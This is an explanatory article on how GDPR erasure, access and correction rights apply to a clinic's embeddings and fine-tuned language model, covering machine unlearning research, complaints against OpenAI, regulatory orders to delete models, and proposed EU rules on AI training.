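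The right to erasure has exceptions. A controller may keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation, exercise freedom of expression, protect public health or deal with legal claims. It may also keep data for research if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. German doctors, for example, must keep treatment records for ten years. If a similar rule applies to the clinic, it can refuse to erase the letters. But no such rule requires it to keep a vector computed from a letter, or a model trained on one, so her request may still succeed for the vectors and the weights. The university could try to rely on the research exception, but it would have to explain why losing the data of one patient out of 2,000 would seriously impair its work.

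### Removing her from the vector database

The clinic can find the teacher's vectors through its list of codes. If it has eight letters about her and cut each into five chunks, the list should lead to 40 vectors. A similarity search can't replace the list, because a query about a teacher with epilepsy will return other patients' letters and may miss a chunk that mentions only a dose. But the list will miss a letter about the teacher's brother that mentions her epilepsy, because that letter is filed under his code. The clinic will find it only by searching the text of the letters for her name.

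The clinic should delete the vectors before it deletes her entries in the list. Otherwise the vectors stay in the database with nothing to show whose they are, although anyone with the encoder could still find them. If that has already happened, the clinic can embed her letters again, split the same way as before, and delete the vectors that match.

A delete command often doesn't remove a vector straight away. In an index that links each vector to its neighbours, removing one breaks paths used to search for others, so many databases mark the entry as deleted, leave it out of search results and remove it later. Qdrant, an open-source vector database, by default cleans up a block of storage only when at least 20 per cent of its entries are marked. In a block of 100,000 vectors, the teacher's 40 are 0.04 per cent, so they could stay on the disk for a long time. A thief who copied the files could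 still see them, even though they would no longer appear in the doctors' searches. To remove them completely, the clinic has to make the database rewrite its storage and rebuild the index, which also recalculates any bucket averages that included her vectors.

Backups are harder because operators usually can't edit a single entry in them. The UK's Information Commissioner accepts that an organisation may put backup data "beyond use" until the normal schedule overwrites it. The clinic would then need a record of the erased codes so it could repeat the deletions if it restored a backup. Some operators encrypt each person's records with a separate key and destroy the key on request, which makes every copy unreadable at once. This works well for stored letters but badly for a search index, which needs readable vectors from many patients at the same time.

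Copies also tend to turn up in places such as caches, query logs, test sets, vectors left over from an older encoder and the file of letters prepared for fine-tuning. Article 19 also requires the clinic to tell every recipient of the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and to name the recipients if the teacher asks. The database company must follow the clinic's instructions anyway. The duty to notify the university is less clear if the vectors are anonymous to it. In *SRB*, the CJEU judged the duty to inform people from the sender's position, and the same reasoning suggests that the clinic should notify the university. The clinic can send the random codes of the 40 vectors without saying whose they are.

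### Requests from people the holder can't identify

Under Article 11, a controller that doesn't know whose data it holds need not collect extra information merely to work out who is making a request. If it can show that it can't identify the person, the rights to access, correction and erasure don't apply unless the person supplies the missing information. A shop that keeps a user vector for one visit, with no account attached, could rely on this, but the clinic can't because it knows its patients.

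Article 11 concerns identifying a person. A developer that can't find anyone in a model's billions of weights might try to rely on it, but if a request has a name on it, the developer already knows whose data to look for and lacks a way to locate it. The person can help by supplying a prompt that makes the model reveal something about them. The EDPB's 2024 opinion suggests that developers accept such reports and try to reproduce them, so that they can judge whether an unlearning technique would help. It lists this among voluntary safeguards, although a developer would struggle to answer an erasure request properly without a similar process. With face templates, the missing information is usually a photograph, so a person may have to send a company like Clearview a new picture to have the old vector removed.

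Brännvall and colleagues point out that a test before release shows little about any one person. The clinic should therefore test its model again with the teacher's letters before it erases any of them.

### Access and correction

Under Article 15, the teacher can ask the clinic whether it processes data about her, why, and who receives it, and she can demand a copy. In *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), the CJEU held that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction. Forty lists of 768 numbers would be faithful but hardly intelligible, so the clinic should also provide the passage behind each vector and explain how the search uses the vectors.

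The clinic can't give a comparable answer for the weights, because they hold no separate record about her. Giving her the whole file would tell her nothing and might expose other patients. It would be most useful for the clinic to tell her which of her letters went into training, what the model outputs when prompted with her name and details, and how thoroughly the clinic looked.

Article 16 lets a patient have inaccurate data corrected. If a letter wrongly records that she had a seizure while driving, the clinic can correct the letter, embed it again and replace the old vector. But not every mistake counts as inaccurate data. In *Nowak* the CJEU said that a candidate can't use this right to correct wrong exam answers, because the script is an accurate record of what the candidate wrote. A doctor's early suspicion that proved wrong may likewise be an accurate record of what the doctor thought,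 though the patient can ask for a note of the later diagnosis.

A developer can try to correct one fact in a model by making a targeted edit to the weights that link a subject to an answer. Nolte and colleagues edited GPT-J to change the surname it gave for the US president. The edited model gave the new name in response to the test prompt and answered an unrelated question as before, but it gave the old name in response to a related prompt. After a similar edit, a model could stop mentioning the teacher's epilepsy when asked about her health but still mention it when asked about her medicines.

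### Five ways to take someone out of a model

| Method | What the clinic does | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Repeats the training without her letters | Removes everything the model learned from them |
| Retraining a partition | Repeats only the part of the training that used them | The same, if the system was built for it |
| Approximate unlearning | Adjusts the trained weights to weaken what they learned from her letters | Often hides the information; removal is uncertain |
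| Editing | Changes the answer to a particular question | Corrects some prompts and misses others |
| Output filter | Blocks answers about her | Leaves the weights as they were |

Full retraining is realistic for the clinic. It can go back to the open-weight model it started from, fine-tune it on the letters of the other 1,999 patients and delete the old version. Full retraining is much less realistic for the developer of a large model. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours of processor time, so each retraining would cost about $62 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

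Partitioning reduces that cost. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. If all of the teacher's letters are in one of ten parts, the clinic has to retrain only that model. Removing data this way was 4.6 times as fast as full retraining on one small dataset and 2.5 times on another, but only 1.4 times for a harder image task. The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. If n requests fall at random among k parts, the expected share of parts to retrain is:

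1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ

With ten parts and ten requests, that is 65 per cent. Each model also learns from less data, and combining several language models to produce good text is harder than combining several classifiers' votes.

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished weights. A simple version continues training with a changed goal:

minimise L(other patients' letters) − λ × L(her letters)

L is the loss, as in ordinary training, and λ sets how strongly the program pushes the model away from her letters. Without the first term, the model would soon lose its ability to write. If pushing too hard makes the model much less likely to write "epilepsy" after her name than after a stranger's, an observer can guess what the clinic tried to hide. The program should aim for the model that full retraining would have produced.

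#### Information that comes back

Recent evaluations suggest that approximate unlearning often leaves the information in the weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of rounding an unlearned model's weights to 4 bits, as people routinely do to run large models on small computers. Models treated with methods that also try to preserve general ability retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget before rounding, and 83 per cent after. These methods change each weight very little, so rounding can undo the change. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, for example, both values become 0.5 when rounded to the nearest tenth.

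Further training can have a similar effect. Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), removed a set of facts from models, then retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on the rest, which could not be inferred from the ones used in retraining. The models regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy on facts learned in their main training. Facts learned in later fine-tuning, like those in the clinic's letters, appeared harder to bring back. But Hu and colleagues found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025) that even loosely related text can restore unlearned material. After training on general articles about Harry Potter, an unlearned model again recited passages from the books. If the clinic chooses approximate unlearning, it should repeat its tests after every update, because training on new letters could restore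 the information it suppressed.

#### Removals that expose someone else

Removing one person's data from a training set can also make another person's easier to extract. Carlini and colleagues found this with images in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). When they removed the training examples most vulnerable to membership inference and retrained the model, examples that had been safe became vulnerable. Models tend to memorise unusual examples, so once the most unusual are gone, the next most unusual stand out. Borkar and colleagues found a similar effect in language models in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025). Removing some people's details could lead a model to memorise other people's, and adding details could raise the memorisation of others by as much as 7.5 times. If the clinic had two patients who were teachers with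 epilepsy and erased one, the other might become the only one in the training data. The clinic should therefore test whether the remaining patients' details can be extracted, as well as the erased patient's, but the risk to others isn't a reason to refuse the erasure request.

### Whether suppressing an output is erasure

The GDPR does not define erasure, so a developer can argue that it means making data unavailable in practice. Most people want a chatbot to stop revealing private facts about them, such as a diagnosis. A filter can do that within hours, while retraining may take months and expose somebody else. This practical reading has some precedent. In 2018 the Austrian data protection authority accepted anonymisation as a form of erasure, and the remedy against search engines has been to remove links from results for a person's name while the original page stays online.

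Under the GDPR, filtering a model's output while leaving its weights unchanged looks much more like restriction of processing than erasure. The GDPR defines restriction as marking stored data to limit its future use, and Article 18 allows it as an alternative to erasure in particular situations. The filter also has to store the person's name. The EDPB mentions output filters, and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", among measures that may help a developer justify its processing, but it does not say that they satisfy a valid erasure request.

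If anonymising data can count as erasing it, as in the Austrian approach, a developer has erased someone's data once nobody is reasonably likely to recover it from the model. On that test, a filter doesn't erase anything for someone who has the weights, and neither does unlearning that ordinary rounding can undo. Unlearning that withstood rounding, further training and serious extraction attempts might count as erasure. A filter is still worth having in the meantime, as long as the developer doesn't describe it to the person as deletion.

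### Two complaints against OpenAI

A complaint by noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna, centres on the difference between blocking and correcting data. The group says ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for noyb's founder, Max Schrems, and that OpenAI refused to correct or erase it because this was impossible, according to The Star's *ChatGPT faces Austria complaint for ‘uncorrectable errors’* (2024). OpenAI offered only to block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. noyb says this would also have hidden everything else about Schrems.

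noyb filed the complaint in Austria in April 2024. The group's case log, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the Austrian authority decided that September that the case was not for it alone. The complaint reached the Irish authority's complaint-handling unit in January 2025 and was still pending at the end of that year.

The other complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was and got the false answer that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025). noyb complained to the Norwegian authority in March 2025 and asked it to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. The Irish authority had taken the lead by June, and noyb still listed the case as pending in January 2026.

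OpenAI has since updated its model so that it no longer makes the claim, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, but noyb argues that the false information may remain in the training data. If ChatGPT invented the story, it was never in the training data, and retraining without documents about Holmen might not stop it. More seriously, the weights might still produce the story in response to a differently worded question. noyb avoids this difficulty by relying on the GDPR's accuracy rule, Article 5(1)(d), which applies to the answer about Holmen wherever the falsehood came from.

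### When an authority can order a model deleted

A patient can ask for her own data to be erased, but a data protection authority has wider powers if the training itself was unlawful, for example because the clinic had no legal basis for using the letters. The EDPB says in its 2024 opinion that an authority may fine the developer, temporarily limit the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority may order the developer to delete the whole dataset, the model or both. It can act without a request from anyone.

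Any such order has to be proportionate. The authority may consider the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, how much personal data is involved, whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible, and what the developer can do to repair the breach, such as retraining. An order to delete the clinic's model would therefore be hard to justify if one patient had refused consent and the clinic could retrain without her data within days, but much easier if the clinic had asked no patients for consent. For a large developer, the cost of retraining counts against deletion, which gives some advantage to whoever builds the most expensive model, though a breach affecting millions of people counts in favour of deletion.

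The EDPB then considers what unlawful training means for later use of the model.

| Situation | Consequence of the unlawful training |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data and its developer uses it | The authority decides case by case; if the developer relies on legitimate interests, the breach weighs against it |
| The model retains personal data and another company uses it | That company is responsible for its own use and should have checked how the model was made |
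| The model is anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not affect later use |

The middle row matters to every organisation that builds on someone else's model, including the clinic. Before it deploys an open-weight model, the clinic should find out where the training data came from, whether any of it came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found the training unlawful. The EDPB expects a more thorough check when the later use poses greater risks to the people in the training data. A developer's declaration under the EU's AI Act that a high-risk system complies with data protection law is relevant but not conclusive. Few developers publish enough about their data for a small clinic to verify much, so it may be able to do little more than read the documentation and look for past rulings.

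One objection to the last row is that a developer can collect data unlawfully, train a model that reveals nobody's personal data and keep the profits. The EDPB replies in part that authorities can still impose corrective measures for the original collection and training. It refers to the full list of measures, which includes deleting the model, but it also says that the GDPR doesn't apply to operating an anonymous model. It is therefore unclear whether an authority could order a developer to delete such a model as a penalty for how it was made.

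#### Italy's fine and its annulment

European authorities have so far made little use of these powers against chatbots. In the best-known attempt, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023 and lifted the ban the next month on conditions. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. According to the judgment by the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante alleged that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before it started, had informed people poorly, had no age checks, had not notified the Garante of a data breach and had not run an earlier information campaign. The Garante did not order OpenAI to delete a model.

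The court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. It accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds without examining the others, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm explains. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante had opened proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches already complete by then. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if there is no final decision yet.

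The ruling therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's training was lawful. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, finds the reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap around a product's launch. A company could release a product, open an EU office once an investigation begins and have the case restart under a new lead authority, although that authority could still pursue the earlier breaches. The Garante could still appeal when Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) was published, the day after the ruling.

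#### American orders to destroy algorithms

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy that data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 it reached a settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented, as well as the models it had developed with users' photographs. The FTC reached similar settlements with the diet company WW over a children's app in 2022, and with the camera maker Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023.

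The FTC ordered the companies to destroy those models so that they would not benefit from data they should not have had or used in that way. It did not have to decide whether the models contained anyone's data, so its approach closes the gap in the EDPB's treatment of anonymous models. But most of these orders are settlements, which set little precedent, and none concerned a general-purpose language model, whose destruction would affect many more users and cost far more.

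### Once the weights are public

If the clinic has published its model, it can't retrieve the copies others have downloaded. Article 17(2) requires a controller that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that the person wants copies erased. The clinic could take the file down, ask websites that host copies to do the same, contact the downloaders it knows of and post a notice. Any organisation that still runs the model would then have to answer the teacher's erasure request as it applies to its own copy. An individual who runs the model for purely personal purposes is outside the GDPR.

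Publishing a corrected version can create a new risk. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), Wu, Pang and colleagues studied an attacker who has a model from before an erasure and one properly retrained without the erased data. In some tests, the attacker extracted the erased text up to about twice as successfully by using the differences between the two models' predictions to guide its guesses. The attack also worked on simulated medical records. Retraining without the teacher's letters removes them from the new weights, but anyone who kept the old file could compare the two and learn what the clinic took out. A clinic that expects erasure requests therefore has a strong reason not to publish its weights.

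### The proposed rules on AI training

The Digital Omnibus would also add rules for AI to the GDPR. In the Commission's version, a new Article 88c would have confirmed that a company may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of its legitimate interests, unless the interests of the people concerned override them. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its use for training is disputed. A new exception in Article 9(2)(k) would have covered sensitive data that ends up in training data or a model despite efforts to keep it out. A company that found such data would have had to remove it or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

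The member states first opposed the provision on legitimate interests, and a compromise text of April 2026 left it out, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The provision returned as Article 88bis in the position they agreed on 21 October. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the balancing of interests remains, and that safeguards and the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. The exception for sensitive data now covers only data that is incidental and residual. According to an earlier note from the Council of the EU, this means cases where the company did not set out to process such data.

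As Cornelißen describes the agreed text, a company may suppress data instead of deleting it only if deletion is technically impossible. That sounds stricter than the Commission's "disproportionate effort". Much would depend on how courts read it, since a company can nearly always retrain a model if it pays enough. Either version would settle part of the dispute over filters by allowing suppression as a fallback for sensitive data. Both also imply that suppression is not the same as deletion. The clinic couldn't use the exception for its patients' letters, because it deliberately trained on health data.

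The strongest criticism of the Council's text comes from noyb's *AI* (2026), in which Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group reads Article 88bis as assuming that an AI company's interests prevail, even for people who were never its customers and for posts written decades ago. It adds that the text's safeguards refer to duties that would apply anyway.

The industry group EAIF (2026) says that legal uncertainty has contributed to European companies' decisions to train models outside the EU, and that this doesn't benefit the people whose data they use. It says the Commission's version created no exception for AI, because the balancing test and the right to object remained. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) also recommended adopting both provisions. If Cornelißen's reading of the October text is right, noyb overstates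 its case when it calls such processing automatically lawful, since a company could still lose the balancing test. But noyb has a point about the safeguards, and a law that names AI training as a legitimate interest would make it harder to argue that a company has no such interest.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. None of these rules applies until the Council and Parliament agree.

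The right to object may also come too late to be of much use. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls it largely theoretical once the data is in a trained model, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. The EDPB has suggested leaving a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and training on it, and offering people an unconditional opt-out before training begins. If the clinic had written to its patients a few weeks before it fine-tuned the model, it could have honoured the teacher's objection by leaving eight letters out of the training data.
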